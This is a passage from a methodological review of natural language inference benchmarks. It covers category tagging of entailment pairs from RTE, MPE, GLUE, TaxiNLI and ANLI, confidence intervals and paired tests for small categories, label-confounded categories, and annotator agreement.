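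The attention model did best on equivalence and phrase hypernymy and tied with the LSTM on word hypernymy. The sum of experts did best on exclusion, compatibility and world knowledge. Lai and colleagues suggest that checking each premise separately helps a model decide whether two activities are mutually exclusive. They warn that results for the smallest categories may not be informative.

### How much of this could be chance

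The intervals show how uncertain each score is. Across repeated samples of the same size, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the model's true accuracy in that category. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that each sub-task of a benchmark should be treated separately because its items are not interchangeable with those in other sub-tasks.

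They also show that the usual textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, is unreliable for small samples. For the attention model's 6 out of 7 on phrase equivalence, it would run from 60% to an impossible 112%. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval. For k correct answers out of n, with z = 1.96, it is:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

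For 11 out of 16, this gives 0.651 ± 0.207, or 44% to 86%. The stricter Clopper–Pearson method gives a similar interval, 41% to 89%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for samples of 15 to 100 items, based on simulations, and provides software that reports no statistics for smaller samples. The table follows that rule and gives no intervals for the two phrase categories. The intervals for the other categories each span at least 30 percentage points. The study reported no intervals, which is common. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

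The models answered the same questions, so the items that one got right and another got wrong can show whether one is better, even when their intervals overlap. McNemar's test checks whether these disagreements favor one model more than chance would explain, and Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant for small samples.

The study doesn't list each model's answers item by item, but the totals limit how statistically significant a gap between models can be. On mutual exclusion, the sum of experts got 18 of 25 items right and the attention model got 15. The evidence for a real gap is strongest if the sum of experts got all 15 of those items right too, leaving three disagreements, all in its favor. The p-value would then be 0.125, and any other pattern that fits the totals would make it higher. The gap therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither can the gap between any two models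 in any other category except world knowledge.

On world knowledge, the sum of experts leads the attention model by 22 to 16. The p-value depends on how many items the attention model got right that the sum of experts missed. It is 0.016 if there were none, and stays below 0.05 only if there was at most one. If the two models' errors were unrelated, there would be about six such items, and the p-value would be about 0.17. This is also the largest gap among 21 possible comparisons (three pairs of models in seven categories), so its size is likely to be partly luck.

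Across the three categories that don't overlap, the sum of experts got 51 of 78 items right and the attention model got 40. The p-value is about 0.08 if the models' errors were unrelated, and lower if they tended to miss the same items, as models often do. This is the best evidence in the table for a real difference between the models, though it comes from grouping the categories after seeing the results.

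The sample may also, by chance, have contained items that were unusually hard for the attention model. On the full development set, from which the sample was drawn, the attention model got about 64% right and the sum of experts about 61%. In the sample, the attention model could have got at most 62 of the 100 items right, even if it answered all 22 items outside those three categories correctly. If both models did as well on these 22 items as on their equivalence and hypernymy tags, the attention model would have about 54 correct answers and the sum of experts about 62. The sum of experts would then lead in the sample despite trailing on the full set, so part of its lead in particular categories may come from which items were drawn.

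### Categories that give away the label

Another problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that every mutual exclusion item in the sample is a contradiction and every compatibility item is neutral. A program that always answers "contradiction" therefore scores 100% on mutual exclusion and 0% on compatibility without using the text of the items, and one that always answers "neutral" gets the opposite scores.

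A high score on mutual exclusion is therefore informative only alongside the score on compatibility. Of the 43 items in the two categories, the sum of experts got 29 right, the LSTM 26 and the attention model 24. Always answering "contradiction" would get 25 right, one more than the attention model.

The same problem affects equivalence, where most labels are entailment. Always answering "entailment" gets 12 of the 16 word equivalence items right, one more than the attention model. This baseline ties with the model on phrase equivalence and beats it by one item on phrase hypernymy. The attention model's apparent skill with synonyms and paraphrases could be little more than a tendency to answer "entailment".

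A label-matched baseline can help separate the two explanations. It predicts a model's score in a category from the model's overall accuracy on each label. On the test set, the attention model correctly labeled 75.9% of entailments, 32.8% of neutral items and 71.5% of contradictions. Word equivalence has 12 entailments and 4 neutral items, so the expected number of correct answers is 12 × 0.759 + 4 × 0.328, or 10.4, compared with the model's actual score of 11.

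| Category | Items | Best constant answer | Attention: expected | Attention: actual | Sum of experts: expected | Sum of experts: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word equivalence | 16 | 12 | 10.4 | 11 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Word hypernymy | 19 | 7 | 11.5 | 10 | 11.0 | 9 |
| Phrase equivalence | 7 | 6 | 4.9 | 6 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Phrase hypernymy | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Mutual exclusion | 25 | 25 | 17.9 | 15 | 16.3 | 18 |
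| Compatibility | 18 | 18 | 5.9 | 9 | 7.7 | 11 |
| World knowledge | 35 | 14 | 22.2 | 16 | 20.8 | 22 |

On equivalence and hypernymy, both models score within two items of what their overall performance on each label predicts, so the results don't suggest a special strength in either category. The sum-of-experts model's lead on compatibility is also about what the baseline predicts, since that model was better at neutral items in general.

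Based on the labels alone, the attention model should have been slightly ahead on world knowledge, but it trailed, scoring about six items below its own expected score. Chance would typically move that score by two or three items. A weakness in world knowledge is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test on new items, though an unlucky sample could also explain some of the shortfall.

Stronger models can also have uneven accuracy across labels. *Multi-turn Inference Matching Network for Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) raised accuracy on MPE to 66.0%, but its model got only 35.3% of neutral items right, compared with 73.1% of contradictions. The baseline would predict 73% on mutual exclusion and 35% on compatibility for this model. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that the model understood exclusive activities much better than compatible ones.

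The category definitions contribute to the overlap between category and label. Giving directions and standing, for example, fit the definition of compatibility, but the study classifies the pair as world knowledge, presumably because the label is entailment. In another item, the captions describe a couple eating ice cream in a park, and "A shirtless man sitting" is a contradiction because someone would probably have mentioned a missing shirt, but sitting shirtless is also compatible with eating ice cream. If annotators need to know the label before they can choose a category, the category partly records the label.

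Young and colleagues limited their work to descriptions without negation, since captions describe what is in a picture. MPE therefore has few if any hypotheses such as "The man is not kayaking". That hypothesis would follow from a premise about a man who is resting, so a model that always answers "contradiction" would get it wrong.

### What a better design needs

A category needs roughly 90 items to narrow the confidence interval to about ten points on either side of a score near 60%. Comparing two models takes more items. If one model is truly ten points better than the other, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of items, a study would need about 230 items in the category to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

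Phrase equivalence makes up only 7% of the sample, so finding 230 such items by random sampling would require tagging about 3,300. That is more than MPE's development and test sets combined, and slightly more than the 3,200 ANLI pairs that one linguist spent several hundred hours annotating. Searching for likely examples would take less work, but the counts would no longer show how common each category is.

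The items in each category should also have a mix of labels. For mutual exclusion, researchers could add negated hypotheses like the kayaking one. Where a mix isn't possible, as with compatibility, they should report the label-matched baseline and the best constant answer next to each model's score. Publishing the models' answers to individual items would let readers run the paired tests that the totals don't allow.

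Lai and colleagues report no agreement figure for their tags, so we can't tell how many would change with a different annotator. A second annotator should tag at least part of the sample without seeing the labels or the first annotator's choices. If the second annotator agreed on the compatibility tags, they would be more than another name for "neutral". Where the two annotators differ, researchers should keep both tags, since people can reach the same label for different reasons.

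## Early inventories of the knowledge needed for textual entailment

Researchers had been sorting RTE pairs by hand for ten years when Lai and colleagues tagged their hundred items. The early studies listed the knowledge a program would need to pass the RTE challenges, and some checked how much of it existed in a form a program could use. Several also measured how much annotators agreed.

### Thirteen kinds of knowledge in one hundred entailments

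In *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007) examined 100 entailments from the third RTE challenge, a quarter of those in its test set. They assumed that a program had dealt with grammar, pronouns and proper names, and asked what other knowledge a reader needs to recognize the entailments. Their thirteen categories include synonyms, hypernyms, and links between nouns and verbs, as in "Marquez is a winner" and "Marquez won". Another covers verbs that imply whether something happened; for example, people who have been "unable to" do something have not done it.

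Three of the thirteen categories cover world knowledge. *General facts* include the fact that a bear that kills people attacks them. *Core theories* cover space, time and goals, and include the rule that anyone who comes from the mountains of Nepal comes from Nepal. *Frames and scripts* describe stereotyped situations. For example, one premise calls a person named Kiesbauer the target of a letter bomb, and the hypothesis is that someone sent Kiesbauer a letter bomb. A reader who knows how letter bombs work would also accept "mailed" or "delivered", but not "thrown at".

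Some of these inferences are intricate. From "the O. J. Simpson murder trial", a reader infers that Simpson was accused of murder. But the phrase could equally describe a trial over Simpson's own murder, as "the Nicole Simpson murder trial" would. Only the mention of "Simpson's attorneys" elsewhere in the sentence suggests that he is alive and therefore the accused.

Clark and colleagues found that general facts were the largest category of knowledge needed, and that very few pairs needed only grammar and simple word relations. Their sample contained no contradictions or neutral pairs, so it can't show what knowledge those require.

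A master's thesis by Garoufi, from the same year, covered more pairs. *Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2014) reports that Garoufi annotated all 400 entailments in the RTE-2 test set using 23 features, and added 100 pairs that were not entailments. For those 100, Garoufi recorded only the most obvious reason the entailment failed. Reasoning was the most common feature, at 65.75% of pairs. This is presumably 263 of the 400 entailments, since 65.75% of 500 is not a whole number.

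In 2010 Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth called for a joint, long-term effort to annotate the steps of each inference. With only a single label per pair, developers get no credit when a program gets one more step right but still gives the wrong answer. They tried this annotation on 210 RTE-5 pairs, matching parts of each hypothesis to parts of its premise, then identifying what connected them.

Cabrio and Magnini thought some of Sammons and colleagues' tags didn't identify the inference needed. In one pair, the premise calls Doña Porcela "a respected traditional healer", and the hypothesis calls her a healer. Sammons and colleagues tagged the pair as containing a named entity and concerning work. Cabrio and Magnini tagged only the dropped modifiers, which seems right, because a program only has to drop them to get from the premise to the hypothesis.

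### Splitting a pair into single steps

Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues, in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, went further and made a separate pair for each step. Their concern was that a developer who adds a synonym module, for example, can hardly measure its effect on ordinary RTE pairs. Any one phenomenon is rare, and it usually occurs together with others. Unlike later methods that break a hypothesis into the separate claims it makes, theirs separates the steps that connect the hypothesis to the premise:

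1. List the phenomena that matter for the label.
2. For each phenomenon, write a general rule, such as "x's y" → "y of x".
3. Apply that rule alone to the premise. The result is a new hypothesis that differs from the premise in only one respect.
4. Label the new pair, and file it with others that involve the same phenomenon.

One RTE-5 premise says that Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderon, seems to be handling drug traffickers well. The hypothesis is "Felipe Calderon is the outgoing President of Mexico", and the label is contradiction. The annotators found three phenomena in this pair and made three new pairs from it, each with the original premise.

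| Phenomenon | Rule as applied | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic opposition | "new" excludes "outgoing" | Mexico's outgoing president, Felipe Calderon, seems to be … | Contradiction |
| Argument realization (how a phrase attaches to its noun) | "Mexico's new president" → "the new president of Mexico" | The new president of Mexico, Felipe Calderon, seems to be … | Entailment |
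| Apposition (two names for one thing, side by side) | "x, y" → "y is x" | Felipe Calderon is Mexico's new president. | Entailment |

Only the change from "new" to "outgoing" causes the contradiction. The other two steps line up the hypothesis with the premise, and both support entailment.

Sometimes a single word requires two inference steps. In another premise, Doris Lessing is the "recipient" of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the hypothesis is that she won it. The annotators first turned the noun into a verb, giving "Doris Lessing received the prize". They then used that sentence as the premise of a second pair, in which "won" replaces "received". The study counts these two verbs as synonyms, although they are interchangeable only for things like prizes.

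Bentivogli and colleagues applied the procedure to 90 RTE-5 pairs, 30 for each label. They sorted the results into 36 phenomena in five groups. (Apposition appears in three of the groups and modifiers in two, depending on what the reader has to do with them.)

| Group | Phenomena | Derived pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 8 | 32 | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Lexical-syntactic | 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
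| Syntactic | 7 | 44 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Discourse | 5 | 44 | 43 | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 68 | 45 | 17 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 206 | 158 | 35 | 13 |

The published total for reasoning is 67, but its three label counts add up to 68, and the overall total of 206 is consistent with 68. General inference from background knowledge was the most common phenomenon, with 40 derived pairs. Synonymy had 11, hypernymy 5 and semantic opposition 3, so these word relations account for only 9% of the derived pairs.

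The 30 contradictions produced 79 derived pairs, 44 of which are entailments, so a phenomenon that occurs in a contradiction is more likely than not to be unrelated to what makes the pair contradictory. Cabrio and Magnini found the same pattern when they extended the annotation to 243 pairs. Synonymy occurred 18 times, including four times in pairs that were not entailments, but all 18 synonym steps were entailments when isolated. They therefore warn against judging a resource such as WordNet by removing it from a system and rescoring whole pairs.

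The two annotators, both with linguistic training, chose exactly the same phenomena for 58 of the 90 pairs. To give credit for partial matches, Bentivogli and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, 2C/(A + B), where A and B are the numbers of phenomena each annotator chose and C is the number they shared. It was 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.86 for entailments to 0.68 for neutral pairs.

Neutral pairs had the highest rate of exact agreement, at 23 of 30, but this is misleading because in 19 of the 23, both annotators found nothing to tag. Usually the hypothesis had introduced new information. The annotators agreed exactly on only four of the other 11 neutral pairs.

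Isolating the steps also leaves the labels unbalanced. Every lexical-syntactic pair, for example, is an entailment. The team tried to construct the missing negative examples by deliberately breaking the rules, such as by reversing "Mangroves are a kind of tree" or replacing "won" with "refused" in the Lessing pair. Two annotators found this difficult and slow, and their agreement was low. Balancing the labels within each category is therefore hard even when researchers write the items themselves. Lai and colleagues' data also lacked this balance.

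### Twenty kinds of common-sense knowledge

Bentivogli and colleagues did not give world knowledge its own category, because they considered it pervasive, and they did not subdivide their 40 general inferences. LoBue and Yates (2011) set out to categorize this kind of knowledge in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*. They started with 600 RTE-5 pairs and discarded the neutral ones and those that depended mostly on grammar, coreference, synonyms or hypernyms, which left 108 pairs.

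One of the two then spent more than three months writing a step-by-step proof for each pair. In one pair, the premise mentions a woman's octuplets and "her six other children", and the hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The proof needs a definition (octuplets are eight children) and arithmetic (8 + 6 = 14). The 108 proofs used 221 such statements of background knowledge, which five undergraduates sorted into 20 types. The counts below are averages over the five, and kappa again measures their agreement.

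| Type | Example | Statements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 36.4 | 0.927 |
| Functionality | A person has only one father | 19.2 | 0.663 |
| Definitions | A "seat" holds one person | 17.2 | 0.633 |
| Preconditions | Naturalized citizens were born elsewhere | 15.8 | 0.775 |
| Support or opposition | Founders support what they found | 14.6 | 0.684 |
| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew are 121 people | 13.4 | 0.968 |
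| Membership | A minister is part of the government | 11.6 | 0.663 |
| Cause and effect | People welcomed into a group belong to it | 10.8 | 0.591 |
| Synecdoche | Russia's president represents Russia | 9.8 | 0.829 |
| Parts | Forests have trees | 8.8 | 0.882 |
| Prominent relationship | "Da Vinci's Mona Lisa" is one he painted | 8.4 | 0.145 |
| Accountability | A nation's military is responsible for its bombings | 7.2 | 0.799 |
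| Omniscience | The text mentions every relevant charge | 7.2 | 0.828 |
| Argument types | Only people adopt children | 6.8 | 0.180 |
| Simultaneous conditions | Organizations pay their employees | 6.2 | 0.203 |
| Mutual exclusivity | People rarely hold government and media jobs at once | 6.0 | 0.640 |
| Probabilistic dependency | Two falling stock prices together suggest a weak economy | 4.8 | 0.297 |
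| Cultural or situational | A half-hour drive is "near" | 4.6 | 0.267 |
| Public entities | Berlusconi is Italy's prime minister | 3.2 | 0.429 |
| Transitivity | Supporting a party means supporting those it supports | 3.0 | 0.459 |

Overall kappa was 0.678, but agreement varied widely between types. The students almost always recognized arithmetic and geography but hardly agreed on prominent relationships. LoBue and Yates partly blame unclear instructions, since one statement could fit both a type defined by topic and one defined by logical form. They ranked the types to settle the overlaps they foresaw. For example, "Canberra is part of Australia" always counts as geography rather than as a part-whole relation, so some of geography's lead comes from the ranking.

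The 20 types cover 215 of the 221 statements, or 97%. This is weak evidence of how well they would cover other data, because LoBue and Yates devised the types to fit these same statements.

The counts also depend on which proof the author wrote. In one pair, Vladimir Putin backs a party that has nominated Dmitry Medvedev for president, and the hypothesis is that Putin supports Medvedev. LoBue and Yates derive the hypothesis by treating support as transitive. In *An Inference-Based Approach to Recognizing Entailment*, Clark and Harrison suggest a narrower rule for the same pair, that anyone who backs a party supports its nominee. This rule is more believable, since people often dislike their allies' allies, and using it would move the statement out of the transitivity type. LoBue and Yates acknowledge that other proofs could need other knowledge, and hope that such differences even out over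 many pairs.

### What the resources of the time lacked

Clark and colleagues looked up their examples in three resources. WordNet covered word relations well. It linked "begin" to "start" and "dismiss" to "throw out", and contained all three of the hypernyms they checked. DIRT, a set of 12 million inference rules extracted automatically from text, supplied three of their nine examples of general facts, including the rule that if X kills Y, X attacks Y. Most of the others did not fit DIRT's format, which links one relation between X and Y to another. FrameNet describes typical situations, such as trials, and their participants, but its descriptions of how the participants are related were in ordinary English, which a program could not readily use.

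Programs did not always benefit from the rules in a database. Clark and Harrison built an inference system for RTE-5 that used WordNet and DIRT, and reran it with each one removed. The full system scored 61.5% on the test set. The score fell to 57.5% without WordNet but rose to 62.7% without DIRT, a gain of about seven pairs in 600. The system had used DIRT rules to find entailments in only 64 pairs, and about half the rules seemed to be invalid. One rule led it to conclude that Bartoli defeated Venus Williams from a premise in which Williams "triumphed over" Bartoli.

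Some failures resulted from a single missing fact. For example, the system did not know that *Slumdog Millionaire* was a movie, so when a premise called Danny Boyle the "Slumdog Millionaire director", it could not infer that he directed the movie.

LoBue and Yates estimate that types familiar from existing collections, such as geography, parts, membership and causes, made up only about 40% of the knowledge in their proofs. They say that projects to collect knowledge automatically had mostly ignored definitions, arithmetic and accountability, and had only recently begun to look at preconditions and functionality. By their counts, these five types account for a third of the statements. Definitions were perhaps less neglected than this suggests, since Clark and colleagues mention two projects that translated WordNet's definitions into logic. WordNet's definition of "convicted" could in principle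 have linked the word to "found guilty", but both projects' translations of it had problems.

### Where word meaning ends

Estimates of how many pairs need world knowledge differ between these studies. Clark and colleagues said the vast majority of entailments need it, and Garoufi found reasoning in about two thirds. LoBue and Yates kept only the 108 RTE-5 pairs that they judged to need much more than language and word relations. About 35% of the 600 RTE-5 pairs are neutral, so the 108 make up about 28% of the roughly 390 that remain. The challenges used different texts, and the studies also defined world knowledge differently. Bentivogli and colleagues, for example, classified geographical knowledge under lexical phenomena, whereas for LoBue and Yates it was the most common type of world knowledge.

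Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch had raised this problem in 2005, in response to the first RTE challenge. They wanted to set limits on the task by separating the kinds of inference that a text supports. "Ann managed to open the window" entails that she opened it, and the word "managed" also conveys, by convention, that this took some effort. "Some students passed" suggests that not all did, because a cooperative speaker would have said "all" if every student had passed. The researchers considered these three kinds of inference well defined, and general world knowledge less so. They argued that some of the challenge's items fitted none of the four categories, and proposed adding items built around clear patterns.

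Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the judgment of ordinary readers should define the task. In an abstract for Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision*, he described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with "any necessary common sense knowledge". Someone searching for whether cell phones affect male fertility wants to find a report that the phones reduce sperm counts, whether the connection comes from the meanings of the words or from knowledge of biology.

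Zaenen and colleagues replied that circumscribing world knowledge does not mean excluding it, which narrows the disagreement considerably. Manning's argument is strong when applied to labeling items, because users of entailment systems want the conclusions that readers would draw, but it is weaker when applied to diagnosing errors, because a developer needs to know whether to add a dictionary entry or a fact about fertility.

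Benchmark builders mostly followed Manning on labels. Cabrio and Magnini later judged that 86 of the 117 entailments in their RTE-5 sample were deductive, meaning that they held in the strict logical sense. The other 31 needed a weaker standard. Even the count of 86 is generous, because it includes an inference from an announcement that Crown Princess Victoria of Sweden was going to marry in 2010 to the conclusion that she will, and an announced wedding can be called off.

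The same dispute applies to "working at a computer" and "doing yoga", a pair that Lai and colleagues tagged as mutual exclusion. One way to test whether the exclusion comes from meaning is to look for an exception that uses both phrases in their normal senses. No animal is both a cat and a dog, however unusual the circumstances. But an office worker could hold a yoga pose at a standing desk while answering email, and a yoga teacher could demonstrate poses while running an online class from a laptop. These scenes are odd, but both phrases describe them correctly, so the two activities exclude each other only usually, and as a matter of fact rather than meaning.

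Under strict logic the label would therefore be neutral. Manning's standard supports the contradiction label, since most readers would assume that a person working at a computer is not also doing yoga. They may assume this partly because they expect a caption to mention a yoga pose at a desk. LoBue and Yates would call this expectation omniscience, the assumption that a text includes everything relevant.

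They also list mutual exclusivity as a type of common-sense knowledge, whereas Lai and colleagues treat mutual exclusion and world knowledge as separate categories. Mutual exclusion is a relation between two descriptions, and world knowledge is one way of knowing that the relation holds. The yoga pair can therefore reasonably have both tags, while "hot" and "cold" would need only the mutual exclusion tag.

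## Large annotated test sets and what they found about models

None of the RTE-era studies tagged more than about 500 pairs, which is too few to score a model in every category. From 2018 on, three teams tagged a thousand pairs or more and tested models on them. Their pairs came from very different sources, which affects what a category score means. Experts wrote the pairs in GLUE's diagnostic set to show particular phenomena. TaxiNLI adds categories to pairs from MultiNLI. The ANLI tags cover pairs that crowd workers wrote to fool a particular model.

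### GLUE: pairs written to show a phenomenon

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) published GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine language tasks with a public leaderboard, along with a separate diagnostic set of 1,104 inference items for studying errors. To build the diagnostic set, they listed phenomena based roughly on FraCaS. For each one, they found a suitable sentence in a source such as news, Wikipedia or Reddit and edited it to make two sentences that differ only slightly. They then labeled each pair twice, using each sentence in turn as the premise.

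For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" leaves open whether "I have never seen a hummingbird" is true, so the label is neutral. In the other direction, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one at rest. The pair has tags for quantifiers and double negation.

The tags form four broad groups with 33 finer categories.

| Group | Items | Finer categories | Example |
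|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | 7 | "I recognize that X" entails X, but "I believe that X" does not |
| Predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom) | 424 | 12 | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke", but not "Jake broke" |
| Logic | 364 | 12 | Having had more than two drinks entails having had more than one |
| Knowledge | 284 | 2 (world knowledge, common sense) | Items that depend on facts about law, geography or social life |

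The group counts add up to 1,440, so many items belong to more than one group.

Six language researchers labeled 100 of the items as entailment, neutral or contradiction, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73. This figure doesn't measure whether they would have chosen the same tags.

Wang and colleagues scored models with R₃, a correlation between the predicted and correct labels. Suppose a model gets c of n items right, tₖ items have the correct label k, and the model gives label k to pₖ items. Then:

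R₃ = (cn − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((n² − Σ pₖ²)(n² − Σ tₖ²))

On R₃, a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A model that always gives the same answer is also assigned 0, so it gains no advantage in a category where one label dominates.

The six researchers averaged 0.80, and the best of 17 models reached 0.28. The table shows four of the models, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | All | Lexical | Structure | Logic | Knowledge |
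|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (CBoW) | 9 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions) | 21 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo word representations | 28 | 30 | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| BiLSTM with CoVe word representations, trained on all GLUE tasks | 18 | 15 | 11 | 18 | 27 |

These models are long obsolete, but their errors are still instructive. The plain BiLSTM scored 70 on universal quantifiers and 53 on words with negative prefixes, such as "unaffordable", but only 4 on double negation. Wang and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that a model could often get the quantifier items right just by spotting a word such as "all". A model that always gives the same answer earns no credit under R₃, but one that relies on such a cue can.

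The best model scored −3 on contexts that reverse hypernymy, as "not" does. The predictions showed that models with attention had learned to detect when one sentence used a more general word, but not how the rest of the sentence changes that word's effect, so they predicted entailment in the wrong direction.

### Why GLUE advises against comparing categories

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing different models on the same category, rather than one model's scores across categories. They advise against concluding from the best model's scores, 35 on structure and 14 on knowledge, that it handled sentence structure better than world knowledge.

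Their reason is that the difficulty of each category depends on which examples the writers chose. Double negation includes the inference from "The market is not impossible to navigate" to "The market is possible to navigate", which a model could get right by canceling "not" against "im-". The hummingbird pair is much harder. If the writers had included more pairs like the market one, every model's double negation score would probably have gone up, although no model had improved. Inference items also have no natural mix that a test set could match, unlike the emails that reach a spam filter.

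Two models that answer the same items face the same difficulty, so a gap between their scores is evidence of a difference between the models. On double negation, adding ELMo raised the plain BiLSTM's score from 4 to 42. On knowledge, the model with CoVe scored 27 and the best overall model scored 14, a difference that an aggregate score would not have shown. The CoVe model had the highest knowledge score of 17 models, however, so luck may account for part of its lead.

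The advice doesn't help with small categories. On restrictivity, which concerns whether a modifier narrows down what a phrase refers to, eight of the 17 models scored exactly −15. Identical scores from such different models suggest that the category has very few items or that the models gave nearly the same answers. A gap of several points in this category could come from one or two items.

The advice also applies most strongly to items that experts wrote specifically for a test set. In a random sample from an existing dataset, such as Lai and colleagues' hundred items, the difficulty of a category at least describes that dataset. A low score on world knowledge would mean that the model struggles with the world knowledge items in that dataset, but it wouldn't show that world knowledge is the model's weakest skill in general.

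### TaxiNLI: categories for existing pairs

TaxiNLI adds categories to 10,071 pairs from MultiNLI. *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance* (K, Sathe and colleagues, 2021) describes its 15 categories, which fall into three groups. Linguistic categories cover inferences that stay within the text. Logical categories include negation, quantifiers, and reasoning about causes, space and time. Knowledge categories cover world facts and taxonomic relations. Annotators marked every category a reader needs to reach the pair's label, but skipped neutral pairs whose sentences were unrelated.

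K and colleagues machine-translated the pairs into nine other languages, including Spanish and Swahili. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and the newer XLM-R, on English MultiNLI and tested them in every language. The transfer gap in the table is a model's accuracy in English minus its average accuracy in the nine other languages, in percentage points. K and colleagues merged some of the 15 categories.

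| Category | Pairs | Share of pairs | Gap, mBERT | Gap, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 2,877 | 28.6% | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| Lexical | 2,724 | 27.0% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Causal | 2,353 | 23.4% | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other deduction (relations, space, time, coreference) | 2,038 | 20.2% | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| Other logic (quantifiers, conditionals, comparatives) | 1,791 | 17.8% | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Factivity | 1,648 | 16.4% | 18.2 | 11.5 |
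| Boolean ("and", "or") | 1,601 | 15.9% | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Negation | 1,376 | 13.7% | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| Knowledge (world, taxonomic) | 602 | 6.0% | 11.6 | 10.5 |

In English, BERT and its successor RoBERTa did well on negation but poorly on causal reasoning and coreference. XLM-R's transfer gap was also smallest for negation. K and colleagues suggest that this is because most languages have standard negative words that a model can match with English ones. The word "not" occurs 543 times in the 1,376 English negation pairs. The exception was Swahili, to which XLM-R's skill with negation transferred badly. Swahili builds negation into the verb, so "I am not singing" is the single word "Siimbi". The poor transfer fits the idea that the model relied on recognizing particular words.

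A small gap between English and other languages can reflect poor performance in English rather than good transfer. K and colleagues report that BERT and RoBERTa had trouble with causal reasoning in English, and the causal gap was among the smallest for both multilingual models.

The multilingual work also gives some evidence of how reliable the categories are. Native speakers tagged 200 translated pairs in Hindi, Spanish and Swahili, and the team compared their tags with the English ones. Accuracy was 69% to 84%, but the F1 score, which ignores categories that both annotators left off and is 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.21 to 0.25.

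Bad translations explain part of this. In Swahili, about 37% of the pairs were fully garbled and another 40% partly so. But Hindi had far fewer bad translations, about 27% in total, and an F1 score of just 0.22, so the annotators probably also reasoned differently. For one correctly translated pair, with the premise "I'm from New York" and the hypothesis "I'm from Texas", two annotators reached "contradiction" in different but sensible ways. The English annotator used world knowledge, while the Swahili annotator thought about the distance between the two places and marked the pair as spatial.

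### ANLI: forty tags for pairs that fooled a model

Williams and colleagues tagged ANLI's 3,200 development pairs. They started with five broad types from the dataset's creators and added a sixth for imperfections, such as spelling errors and ambiguous labels. Three researchers then read pairs from the first round and agreed on finer tags, for a total of 40.

*Numerical* covers quantities, dates and ages. *Basic* includes word relations, negation, comparatives and idioms. *Reference* covers pronouns and names. *Tricky* covers word order, implied meanings and wordplay. *Reasoning* covers outside facts, judgments of plausibility, and containment, such as Germany being in Europe. This table shows how many pairs in each round have at least one tag of each type.

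| Round | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 31.4% | 24.5% | 29.5% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 41.2% | 29.4% | 29.1% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 20.3% | 50.2% | 27.5% | 25.6% | 63.9% |

How closely a second annotator would reproduce these figures varies by type. The 2020 preprint by Williams and colleagues reports agreement of 92% for broad tags and 75% for finer ones, but its own table shows roughly the reverse. The published version of 2022, which uses 300 pairs instead of 200, gives 72% for broad tags and 91% for finer ones. The finer tags score higher mostly because they are rare. For numbers used as names, such as a player's shirt number, the experts agreed 97.5% of the time in the preprint, yet kappa was −0.01, which means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

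Among the broad types, kappa was 0.68 for Numerical, 0.45 for Basic, 0.27 for Reference, 0.25 for Tricky and only 0.16 for Reasoning. The Numerical counts are therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that about 60% of ANLI pairs need reasoning depends heavily on one person's judgment.

The main expert annotator averaged 5.6 tags per pair and the second expert 6.5, but only 2.8 were the same. The Dice coefficient was therefore about 0.46, compared with 0.78 for Bentivogli and colleagues' 36 phenomena. ANLI's long passages probably make the task harder because they give a reader more facts to draw on.

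Williams and colleagues tested the three models that ANLI's writers had tried to fool and five newer ones. Overall accuracy was still low, so they reported the average probability that each model gave to the correct label. A model that spread its probability evenly over the three labels would score 0.33. These are the newer models' results for all three rounds combined.

| Model | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
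|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| BART-Large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| XLNet-Large | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

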